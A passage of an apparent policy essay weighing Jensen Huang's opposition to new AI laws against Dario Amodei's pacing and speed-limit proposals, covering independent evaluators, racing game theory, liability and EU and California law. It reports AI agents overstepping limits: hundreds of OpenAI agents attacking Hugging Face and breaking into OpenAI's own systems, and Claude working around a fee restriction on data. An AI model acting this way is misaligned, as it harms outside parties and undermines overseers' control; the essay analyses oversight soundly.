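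Internal use also removes the market pressure that Huang was counting on. He argues that companies are careful because the market will not appreciate an unsafe product. But customers can't refuse a model they have never seen, and Hugging Face could not have avoided the attack by switching to another supplier. Models that stay inside a company therefore need some check other than customer choice.

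### Who should judge a company's confidence

Huang would leave the judgement to each company. The developer knows its model best, holds the records, and can stop a run within minutes, which no regulator could do. But it has also invested money and months of work in the model, which gives it a reason to continue. That could lead even honest staff to dismiss a real warning as a false alarm.

Soon after the Hugging Face incident, METR had proposed that AI companies log cases of agents misbehaving and submit the most serious to deeper independent investigation, according to The Decoder. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues in August was an early trial of the idea, and two longer arrangements followed in the autumn. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and OpenAI described agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded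 assessments* (2026).

| | Who examines the company | What they can examine | What the company can keep out of print |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Two METR staff and one Redwood researcher | Mostly one week of the incident, over six days on site; more than a thousand unredacted transcripts | Any non-public information beyond the basic terms of the work |
| Anthropic, October | Six METR staff | Access similar to an employee's | Narrow redactions, but no veto over reports |
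| OpenAI, November | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | Whatever falls within each organisation's agreed scope | Confidential information; OpenAI can also ask for a delay |

The August investigation shows that outside investigators are useful, but that much depends on the terms they work under. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI and produced a detailed account of how hundreds of agents had come to cooperate. But their scope excluded the earlier trouble during training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the company's planned fixes. Anyone judging whether OpenAI's renewed confidence was justified would have needed to know about all three.

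OpenAI could remove almost anything non-public from the published account. The investigators protected themselves by stating at the top that, except where marked in the text, the redactions had removed nothing important to their conclusions. A simple statement like this would probably be good for the newer agreements too, because a missing paragraph is less of a problem when readers know it is missing.

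Anthropic's arrangement looks stronger on paper because the METR staff have broad access and may find a problem that nobody thought to include in the scope. Anthropic's other evaluators, however, have less access and narrower rights to publish. OpenAI has chosen more organisations, which should bring a wider range of methods, but assessors with fixed scopes can miss problems that fall between them. Publication delays also matter more in AI than in banking, since a developer may have moved on to another model by the time the report appears.

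METR took part in all three arrangements, so much of the outside checking at two of the largest developers depends on one nonprofit. Outside testers can also make the mistakes they look for. AISI, a specialist government tester, ran an exercise that affected real people because it had given a model internet access.

These agreements cover what evaluators may see and publish. The companies still decide whether to stop a test or a release, and Karpf's objection about bank supervisors suggests that this power is different from access. Huang could accept such agreements without retracting anything he said at Dreamforce, because each company chose to invite its evaluators.

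## Speed and safety under competition

Huang also said, in Newtalk's account, that speed and safety were not an either-or choice and that a company could certainly have both.

Huang may have meant that a single developer can work fast and still make a safe model, or that several developers can all do so while competing for the same customers. The claim about a single developer is easier to defend, because a company that would be careful without competitors may feel unable to be careful when a rival is about to release a better model.

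### What safety costs a single company

Cars have become both faster and safer over the past century. Huxiu illustrates Huang's view with bumpers and airbags. AI may well follow the same course over decades. But in any given month, a developer has a fixed number of researchers and chips, and those it assigns to safety tests can't also train the next model. Amodei's forecast covers only 6 to 12 months, so this short-term tradeoff matters more to his argument than the long-term trend.

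Most of the companies in Huang's audience would lose little in the short run by slowing down. A retailer that spends three extra weeks testing a customer service agent loses what the agent would have saved in that time. Frontier developers lose more. OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that stricter requirements are slowing its releases. It had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and put its largest planned training run on hold, which supports the claim, although a company recovering from an embarrassing incident has a reason to advertise its caution.

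Safety measures can also reduce a model's capability instead of slowing its development. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The example supports Huang's position because Moonshot made its model somewhat safer with a loss that most customers will not notice, although security staff who use AI to find flaws in their own systems might.

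Even with the removal, the new model was far better at hacking than Moonshot's previous model, which scored only 33 percent. Without the removal, it would have scored 57.5 points higher than the previous model. The safety measure reduced that increase by 9.5 points, or about a sixth.

### Capability growth during a safety project

METR tracks AI progress with a measure called the time horizon, which Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) defined as the time humans typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate. A model with a time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need only minutes.

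In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI models' time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Bloom and colleagues had earlier found a doubling time of about seven months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

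Suppose a developer begins a 12-month project to make its agents stay within their assigned tasks, and keeps improving its models in the meantime. If the models' time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will double about 3.3 times before the project is finished, which is roughly tenfold growth. If the doubling time were twice as long, the time horizon would grow about 3.2-fold.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 12 months | Growth | What a 27-hour horizon becomes |
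|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 3.3 | About 10-fold | About 270 hours, or nearly seven 40-hour weeks |
| 7.2 months | 1.7 | About 3.2-fold | About 86 hours, or a little over two such weeks |

At the current rate, the team would start with models that can do a few days' work and finish with models that can do almost two months' work. Safeguards that suit the early models may fail on the later ones. The slower rate is close to the one Bloom and colleagues found in 2025, when few people thought AI progress had stopped. Amodei's remark that progress would "still seem fast" under pacing is therefore reasonable, at least if pacing meant halving the rate.

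The same arithmetic gives an idea of how long a slowdown would delay a critical level of capability. If that level is ten times today's time horizon, models will reach it in 12 months at the current rate and in 24 months at half that rate. The delay is the extra year Amodei hopes for, but developers would have to keep to the slower rate for two years to get it. If the critical level is only about three times today's time horizon, halving the rate delays it by six months.

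These figures illustrate Amodei's worry but do not measure risk. A model with ten times the time horizon is not ten times as dangerous, and it could be less dangerous if it were much better aligned. A sensible safety team would also update its methods as new models arrived instead of working on an old model for a year.

### How reliable the doubling time is

METR's trend has held up well in at least one reanalysis. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. A 10 percent change would make growth over 12 months about 8-fold or 13-fold instead of 10-fold. The time horizons are much less certain, since a plausible systematic error would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler also could not test whether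 METR used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

Growth could slow by itself. *metr time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, forecast that the pace would probably fall back in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of developers' spending on computing. METR's November figure shows no sign of this yet, but the forecast covers another year.

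A more serious objection is that METR's tasks may be tidier than real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimated task length was 33 times what AI could handle inside OpenAI and 41 times what it could handle inside Google. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's extrapolated trend.

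If Naam is right, a safety team has more time than the tenfold figure suggests, and Huang's advice looks less risky. But hacking resembles METR's tasks more than most office work does. An agent that tries to break into a server gets quick feedback on whether it succeeded, and developers can train it on thousands of practice targets. An agent could therefore become good at hacking, which is all Amodei's botnet scenario requires, well before it can run a research project.

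### Whether faster AI speeds up safety work

The arithmetic so far is based on a fixed speed for safety work, but better AI could make that work faster. Suppose AI lets the safety team finish its 12-month project in six months. The time horizon then grows about 3.2-fold during the project, the same as if the project had taken a year and capabilities had improved at half the rate. This is probably the best argument for Huang's view, because a developer could then close the gap without slowing down.

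Better AI has already helped with some safety work. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of misbehaviour. Reading them at one minute each would take a person about 4,000 years of full-time work, so the search had to be automated. The monitors that watch agents are often AI models too, and may improve along with the agents. Amodei says that researchers learn far more from today's models than they did from those of 2023, which means that past speed has helped alignment research.

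AI is less useful for safety work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its researchers judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

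This is probably because reinforcement learning works best when software can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. A flaw in a safety test may not be clear until a model has passed the test and then misbehaved. Capability research also needs judgement, for example in choosing a new research direction, but more of it consists of writing code and running experiments with measurable results.

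AI already seems to be speeding up capability research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) as finding that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The uncertainty range is about 1.3 to 3 times, and METR thinks AI's contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. METR could share this conclusion freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly.

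Anthropic said in a filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, as Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The threshold is roughly twice the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much. Cotra, who works for METR but had no part in the assessment, takes the statement to mean that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

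Huang's view depends on safety work speeding up at least as much as capability work, so an equally careful estimate of the speedup in safety research would help a great deal. The evidence so far favours Amodei's assumption that safety work won't speed up as much, but not by a wide margin. The outcome also depends partly on how developers divide their AI's time between alignment and building the next model, and competition affects that decision.

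### A game with two companies

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others decide, offers a simple way to examine the claim that competing companies can all be fast and safe. In this example, two developers, A and B, each decide whether to be careful or to rush, without knowing the other's choice. Each cares only about its own payoff. The payoffs are invented numbers that stand for profit.

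| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A rushes** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by rushing. A therefore does better by rushing whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both rush and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

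Both companies in this example can make a safe product, so Huang would be right about each of them separately but wrong about the market, where neither can be careful without losing the business to its rival.

Now suppose that rushing carries an expected penalty of 2, whether from customers, courts or a regulator.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
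| **A rushes** | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets −1, B gets −1 |

If B is careful, A now gets 3 by being careful and 2 by rushing; if B rushes, A gets 0 and −1 respectively. Both companies therefore choose care without having to make an agreement or trust each other. Any expected penalty above 1 would have this effect, because a company gains 1 by rushing in the original game. Huang is therefore right about a competitive market if each company expects the penalty for rushing to exceed the gain.

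An expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. A 20 percent chance of losing 10 gives an expected penalty of 2, and so does a 2 percent chance of losing 100. If rushed work is rarely detected, the penalty has to be very large to have the same effect. Huang relies on the market to impose that penalty, and whether the market, the courts or governments do so is a legal question.

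The real industry differs from the game in ways that mostly make it harder for developers to be careful. There are more than two frontier developers, and a single one that rushes can put pressure on the rest. If five developers each independently had a 90 percent chance of being careful, there would be a 41 percent chance that at least one rushed. Recursive self-improvement increases the reward for being the only one to rush, since a developer that gets ahead can use its better model to get further ahead. The payoffs also leave out harm to people outside the companies, so the outcome when two developers rush may be worse than their low profits indicate.

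The game may make mutual care look harder to achieve than it is. If customers' distrust cut a lone rusher's payoff from 4 to 2, a company would do best to be careful when its rival was careful, even without a penalty. It would still rush if it expected its rival to, because 1 is better than 0. To be careful, each company would need only a credible assurance that its rival was being careful too.

### Altman's objection and Amodei's reply

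Sam Altman addressed this kind of assurance in his Dreamforce interview with Benioff. According to Huxiu's Chinese translation, which may not be close to his wording, he said he was a little disappointed by the debate. He complained that some companies had begun to argue that they would slow down only if their rivals did, and would be responsible only if others were. Altman called this very dangerous. If a rival started behaving recklessly tomorrow, the public could fairly ask whether such a company would feel free to do the same.

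Altman did not name Anthropic in Huxiu's account, but the objection fits the company fairly well, since Anthropic did not want to pause alone. The objection applies to only part of Amodei's plan, because Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators regardless of what its rivals did. Altman was also willing to admit such evaluators at OpenAI.

A conditional promise can still be useful because developers choose between care and rushing again with every new model. Suppose A and B each promise to be careful as long as the other is, and to rush in every later round if the other cheats. A company that cheats gets 4 instead of 3 in that round, but 1 instead of 3 in every round after it. If it values each round at more than a third of the one before, the later losses outweigh the gain, so it is better off keeping the promise even without an outside penalty.

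The promise weakens if cheating takes time to discover. If B notices only after two rounds, A collects the extra profit twice. A then keeps its word only if it values each round at more than about 58 percent of the one before. Embedded evaluators would help by shortening the delay, which supports Amodei's view that they come first. The promise also fails if a company thinks the next model could decide the whole contest, because it would have little reason to care about later rounds. Fast recursive self-improvement would encourage that belief.

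Altman's alternative is for each company to act responsibly whatever its rivals do. This is admirable, but in the game without a penalty, the careful company gets 0 whenever its rival rushes. If it stayed careful for years while its rivals rushed, it would probably fall behind, and less careful companies would build the most advanced models. But Altman is right that conditional promises are easy to make excuses for breaking. Developers train their models in private, so each can plausibly claim that somebody else sped up first.

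The two positions are compatible if they apply to different things. A company can always keep to a minimum standard, such as live monitoring of dangerous tests, and let only its pace depend on its rivals. Altman's question about a reckless rival is a good argument for the fixed minimum but a weaker one against agreeing on speed, since a developer that has met the minimum does not become irresponsible by declining to slow down further on its own.

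On 23 September, eight days after Dreamforce, Altman promised the UN Security Council a slowdown at OpenAI and argued for frontier AI standards within and between countries, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. His promise had no reported condition.

In his essay, Amodei writes that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, in which companies cut corners on safety because their rivals do. He also describes the "race to the top" that Anthropic has tried to start since its founding, in which companies compete to be the safest. This is close to Huang's idea that customers reward a good product, so for years both men relied on competition in a similar way. By September, Amodei no longer thought that competition was enough.

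If A and B slow down together, each company's payoff rises from 1 to 3 and neither loses its place. This is why Amodei thinks developers could coordinate a slowdown without losing their commercial advantage. But in the single-round game, each company can get 4 by breaking the agreement while the other keeps it. An agreement therefore needs a way to detect cheating and a reason not to cheat. It also has to include every developer capable of taking the lead, and the obvious difficulty is including China's developers.

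### The talks on a joint safety body

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were discussing a common standards body before Amodei published his essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, had publicly proposed something similar on 14 July. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that he wanted a US-led body based on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

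OpenAI confirmed on 15 September, the day of the Dreamforce keynote, that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create an AI standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told a briefing in Washington that the three companies had been cooperating on safety for several weeks (Kitson, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, 2026). OpenAI was therefore negotiating shared standards when Altman criticised companies that wait for their rivals. These positions are consistent if the standards are a minimum that each company would accept anyway.

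The companies first wanted the federal government to oversee the body. The White House drafted an executive order for a partnership between government and industry, but the draft stalled, which Stan attributes to a lack of support within the Trump administration. 李 adds in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that Huang and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had publicly opposed the plan. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it would get further involved.

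If 李's account is right, Huang's opposition helped turn a government-backed body into one that the industry would run alone. That is much closer to his advice that companies should decide for themselves.

On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight. They tentatively called the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its planned work, as 李 and 金融界 describe it, includes:

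- supporting tests by outside organisations before a company deploys a model
- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- turning the companies' earlier voluntary commitments into specific practices
- setting qualifications for independent auditors.

The working group had not decided whether the body should also test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, but some members of the group doubted that it had the resources to test increasingly complex models.

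Most of this would make a developer's behaviour easier for its rivals to see, so it could help conditional promises work. The body's reported tasks would provide the common safety standards in the second step of Amodei's plan, but not the limits on the rate of progress, which are the part that would slow developers down.

The new body would also lack much of what makes FINRA effective. American law requires most brokerage firms to belong to FINRA, a federal agency supervises it, and it can fine its members or expel them from the business. Stan reports that the new body's enforcement powers had not been set out. Without government backing, it could punish members only in ways they had agreed to, and a company that disliked a ruling could leave, so the penalty in the two-company game would be very small.

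Membership is another weak point. 李 reports that the first round of assessments was not expected to include Meta or many developers of open models, though the standards could cover their models later if they became capable enough. If those developers rushed, the three members would lose customers to them by being careful. Some people in the industry worried instead that three leading companies would write standards that kept smaller competitors out. Both problems could arise at once, since a standard too weak to restrain a large outsider can still be too expensive for a small one to meet.

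The companies had made more progress on choosing leaders than on the rules. They had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI until June, about becoming chief executive. Candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, the founder of METR. Her technical knowledge would be useful, but METR already takes part in much of the outside checking at OpenAI and Anthropic, and it would be better if the organisation that sets the standards were not so close to one that checks them.

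As of early December, the three companies do not appear to have launched the body, though they aim to do so by early 2027. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If both timetables hold, the companies may well choose their auditors before the body that is supposed to set auditors' qualifications starts work.

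## Laws, lawsuits and the market

In the two-company game, both developers choose to be careful once each expects to lose more than it gains by rushing. In his answer at Dreamforce, Huang assumed that companies in the market already stand to lose more than they gain by rushing, so they can decide for themselves without new laws.

*Нам не потрібне регулювання ШІ — каже Дженсен Хуанг з Nvidia* (Сизов, 2026) quotes Huang's answer in Ukrainian translation, at more length than most reports. Huang called safety an engineering problem, not a legal one. He said an AI system is complicated but is still a computing system that people develop. Сизов takes this to mean that people can manage AI under existing laws.

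That doesn't quite follow, since aircraft safety is an engineering problem too and has plenty of laws.

Huang also did not say which market forces he had in mind. He could have meant customers leaving, victims suing under existing law, or companies protecting their reputations. Mark Zuckerberg wrote on the same day that AI laboratories have a natural incentive to make safe AI, according to Herrera's *Salesforce's Marc Benioff to AI industry* (2026) in Fortune.

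Two days later, at a meeting on AI hosted by King Charles, Huang qualified his position, saying that lawmakers should regulate products rather than regulate AI like social media (Stanciuc, 2026, *Regulate the products*). Cars and medical devices already have regulators, whether or not they contain AI. "No new laws" may therefore have meant no laws aimed at AI models themselves. This position is more reasonable than the headline suggests, but it leaves no regulator responsible for a model that is not yet part of a product.

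### Customers who leave

If an AI agent deletes a company's files or leaks its data, the company can switch to another supplier and warn others. This threat works quickly, and the company doesn't need a lawyer to make it. It is probably the strongest pressure on developers to fix ordinary faults, such as unreliable answers, and most of the businesses in Huang's audience worry mainly about these.

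But customers who protect themselves don't necessarily protect anyone else. An external cost is harm that a company causes to others and does not pay for. The usual example is a factory that pollutes a river while its customers live elsewhere and like its low prices. AI agents can create the same problem. When Claude worked around a restriction on data that required a fee, it harmed the data's owner, but a customer who got the data for free might have been pleased.

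Сизов objects that even companies with the best intentions ship faulty products with consequences nobody foresaw. Customers can punish such a company only after the fault appears, and they can hardly punish it at all for a model it does not release.

### Lawsuits and Benioff's position

Benioff was more specific than Huang about what should happen to a careless company. In an interview on the afternoon of the keynote, he told Herrera that product liability law could hold AI companies to account, much as it makes a carmaker liable when a vehicle malfunctions. Fortune summarized his position in its headline as "Regulate yourselves or get sued". He declined to say whether governments should regulate AI companies.

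Benioff and Huang both want companies to police themselves, but they differ on what happens if a company fails to do so. Huang says it loses customers, while Benioff says it can also end up in court. People who never bought anything from the company may be able to sue, so lawsuits can make it pay for some external costs, which is an advantage over relying on customers.

Courts also have an advantage over legislatures in dealing with a new technology, because they can apply the old duty of reasonable care to an accident nobody imagined. A legislature has to foresee a danger before it can write a rule against it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes a June essay in which Amodei himself complains that legislation "moves very slowly". Someone who shares Huang's view could fairly cite that slowness as a reason to rely on existing law.

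The attack on Hugging Face shows where lawsuits are weak. OpenAI had not sold the prototype mainly responsible, so rules about defective products fit the case badly. Hugging Face could try to show that OpenAI was negligent, meaning that it failed to take reasonable care. But many American courts limit negligence claims for purely financial losses, and a victim first has to find out whose agents attacked it. Benioff argued that the companies should take responsibility because only they know what is going on in their laboratories. A lawsuit might fail for the same reason, since the victim would have to prove what happened there.

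A company cannot pay more than it is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit stops growing once the damage from an accident exceeds that amount. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

Suppose a developer runs a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion of damage, which is within the range Amodei fears from a swarm of agents. The expected damage is $500 million a year. If the developer could pay at most $50 billion, its expected loss is $50 million a year. A safeguard that removed the risk for $200 million a year would be worth buying for society but not for the developer, even if the courts caught every culprit. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, but it would require a law.

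Benioff said that companies must take responsibility "before people are hurt". Lawsuits come after the harm, so liability can achieve this only by deterrence. It will push a developer to prevent accidents that are likely to be traced to it and whose damages it could afford to pay. The accidents that worry Amodei most are much larger than that, so liability would do less to prevent them.

Europe had to pass new legislation to make lawsuits over software easier. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software, including AI, as a product. But only individuals can claim compensation under it, so it would not have helped a company in Hugging Face's position.

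### Reputation

A developer's reputation matters to customers, investors, officials and researchers deciding where to work. It can suffer from an accident during testing or from harm to people who aren't customers. Developers therefore have a reason to prevent such harms even when they wouldn't lose customers over them.

Amodei offers some of the best evidence that this works. When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes in his November essay that once a few have done so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He calls such pressures "market-like forces" and compares them to Adam Smith's invisible hand. This is his account of his own company's influence, but it's plausible because AI researchers are scarce and can be choosy.

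Benioff suggested strengthening this pressure with a list like the Fortune 500 that ranks companies by their ethical standards. Such a ranking would let outsiders compare companies, provided that its compilers could find out what the companies were doing.

That is difficult because reputation depends on what becomes public. After OpenAI's accident, Anthropic searched its old records, found several accidents of its own and published them. A developer that never looked would have had nothing embarrassing to publish, so unless people give credit for candour, companies can protect their reputations by not looking.

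A disaster at one laboratory may well make the public trust all of them less, so the careless company would bear only part of the damage to reputations. The most a company can lose from a ruined reputation, as from a lawsuit, is its whole business.

### The laws that already existed

Karpf gives a more basic reason to doubt that the market can replace law, which is that regulations shape market incentives by rewarding some uses of a technology and punishing others. Legislators and judges decide, for example, whether victims can sue a company, and that changes the company's incentives.

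Benioff was right to tell ABC7 San Francisco that regulations around AI models already existed, though "no new laws" can also leave the impression that developers had none to obey. By the time of the keynote, two of the most important were in Europe and California.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. The Commission can act while customers are still buying a model, and restricting sales can make the provider lose those customers.

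California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mostly on disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents to the state, and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law also protects employees who raise concerns. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with billions in revenue. A loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone, so the attack on Hugging Face would not have qualified on that ground.

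The US had no comprehensive federal AI law in September, though Congress was considering narrower bills. *黄仁勋：AI安全无需新立法，市场力量已足够* (鲍奕龙, 2026), a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes several. One proposal, led by Senator Bernie Sanders, would pause work on superintelligence until federal safety rules were complete. The bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to limit, pause or shut down those systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown if a system showed signs of getting out of control in a way that could cause a catastrophe.

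Huang expressed a surprisingly similar view later in September. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut down* (2026) reports his view that laboratories unable to contain their experiments should close. Huang and the bill's sponsors agree about what should happen to an uncontrollable system, but the bill would let a government department make the decision if the company did not.

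### The dispute over the EU's research exemption

The European rules may have the same gap as Huang's release rule. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. Some lawyers argued that the Commission had no authority over such tests because the AI Act exempts research, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

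The lawyers have a good textual argument. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, and OpenAI had no plans to release its prototype. If the lawyers are right, a developer could break into other companies' computers during a test without breaching the Act, although other laws would still apply.

The Commission can point out that the Act's exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and that the agents attacked real servers. OpenAI could answer that it had planned a simulation, and that an accident does not turn a simulation into a real-world test. The Commission probably has a stronger argument in another part of the Act, which requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. The exemption is also harder to claim for models already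 on the market, as some of the models in Anthropic's incidents were.

The Commission seems willing to test the question. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. If the lawyers' reading prevails, Europe would need a new law to regulate the kind of accident that caused the most concern in 2026.

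### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's November essay proposes an American law that would cover models from the start of training. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, summarises the five principles:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks whenever it starts training a frontier model or using it internally, and discloses serious incidents.
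2. **Testing and auditing.** The government or licensed outside organisations test the models, with power to block both releases and internal training.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every company covered by the law has to admit them.
4. **A speed limit.** A company waits for a set period before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** Above certain levels of capability, a company may not train or deploy a model unless its safety and security have improved to match.

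The second and fifth principles would do the most to change who decides, because they might require a company to stop. This largely answers Karpf's complaint that outside assessors have no power to punish.

Amodei had been moving in this direction since at least June, when he called for mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* noted that several states already required companies to publish their safety practices. He supported those laws but thought transparency alone was no longer enough.

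He also wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further in most areas (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Developers might then have to follow many different sets of rules. One national standard would be simpler, but a weak one could cancel stronger state laws.

Anthropic adopted a version of the speed limit at once. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making later models more capable, though it can still use it for safety and security work. Anthropic also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company has paused the general release of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve, and is moving more than 100 further technical staff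 to safety work, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

No law required any of this, which is a point in Huang's favour. But Amodei recommends that everyone wait 60 to 90 days, and his own company chose 14. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes the difference to the pressure on AI companies to keep up with competitors and satisfy investors. The gap of at least 46 days roughly shows how far even a willing company falls short when it acts alone. Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and says the period may grow.

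Investors did not seem to mind the caution. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. One morning's share price proves little, but it does not suggest that investors punish every delay. Constantin points out, however, that a day before Amodei announced that Anthropic would slow down self-improvement, Google DeepMind had credited that process for the leap in its Gemini model.

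### Objections to the speed limit

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which operators lower into a nuclear reactor to keep the reaction from running away. Several critics think the waiting period is much too short.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the proposal in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI), or AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because the company continues its research during the wait with its previous model, which is only slightly worse.

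In September Amodei had hoped that pacing would add a year or two. A delay of 126 days is about a third of a year. The exact figures are not very reliable because they come from one model of a process nobody has observed, but the reason behind them is convincing.

The proposal is more useful as protection against a sudden acceleration than as a way to slow progress now. However quickly developers learn to train models, a 60-day wait would let the gains from a new model feed back into research at most about six times a year, compared with about 26 times under a 14-day wait. Neither limit matters much while new models arrive every few months. A 60-day wait would give much better protection than a 14-day one because, if automated research shortened that interval to a few weeks, the longer wait would slow the process considerably and the shorter one would barely affect it.

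Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had read Amodei's September essay as an offer to slow to 50, but now thinks the offer is closer to 85. He himself wants to stop the car. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that dangerous capabilities are six generations of models away, in which case six 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks.

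In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project criticises Amodei's essay for relying on domestic law. Amodei writes that with the right choices people can make the risks of AI "very small". Lifland thinks this would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement will probably be necessary. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts his optimism more than he argues for it. The critics have a point, because if alignment turns out to be very hard, even a perfectly enforced speed limit will not provide enough time.

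The speed limit would also be hard to enforce. Someone would have to decide when a model is "significantly more capable" than the last one, and a developer could avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps. Someone would also have to separate capability research from safety research, but the same work can serve both. A better method for finding mistakes in a model's reasoning, for instance, may make the model safer and more capable. Embedded evaluators could catch the clearest abuses, so the fourth principle depends heavily on the third.

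The most serious objection from Huang's side is that officials with the power to block training have a reason to use it too often. They may face a public scandal if they wrongly allow a dangerous model, but may never hear from the patients or businesses that a wrongly blocked model would have helped. Companies have the opposite bias, since they gain from going ahead and others bear part of the harm. A good law would need to correct the companies' bias without making officials too cautious, perhaps by setting deadlines for decisions and allowing appeals. At Dreamforce, Huang addressed only the danger of too much government.

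### The White House Accord

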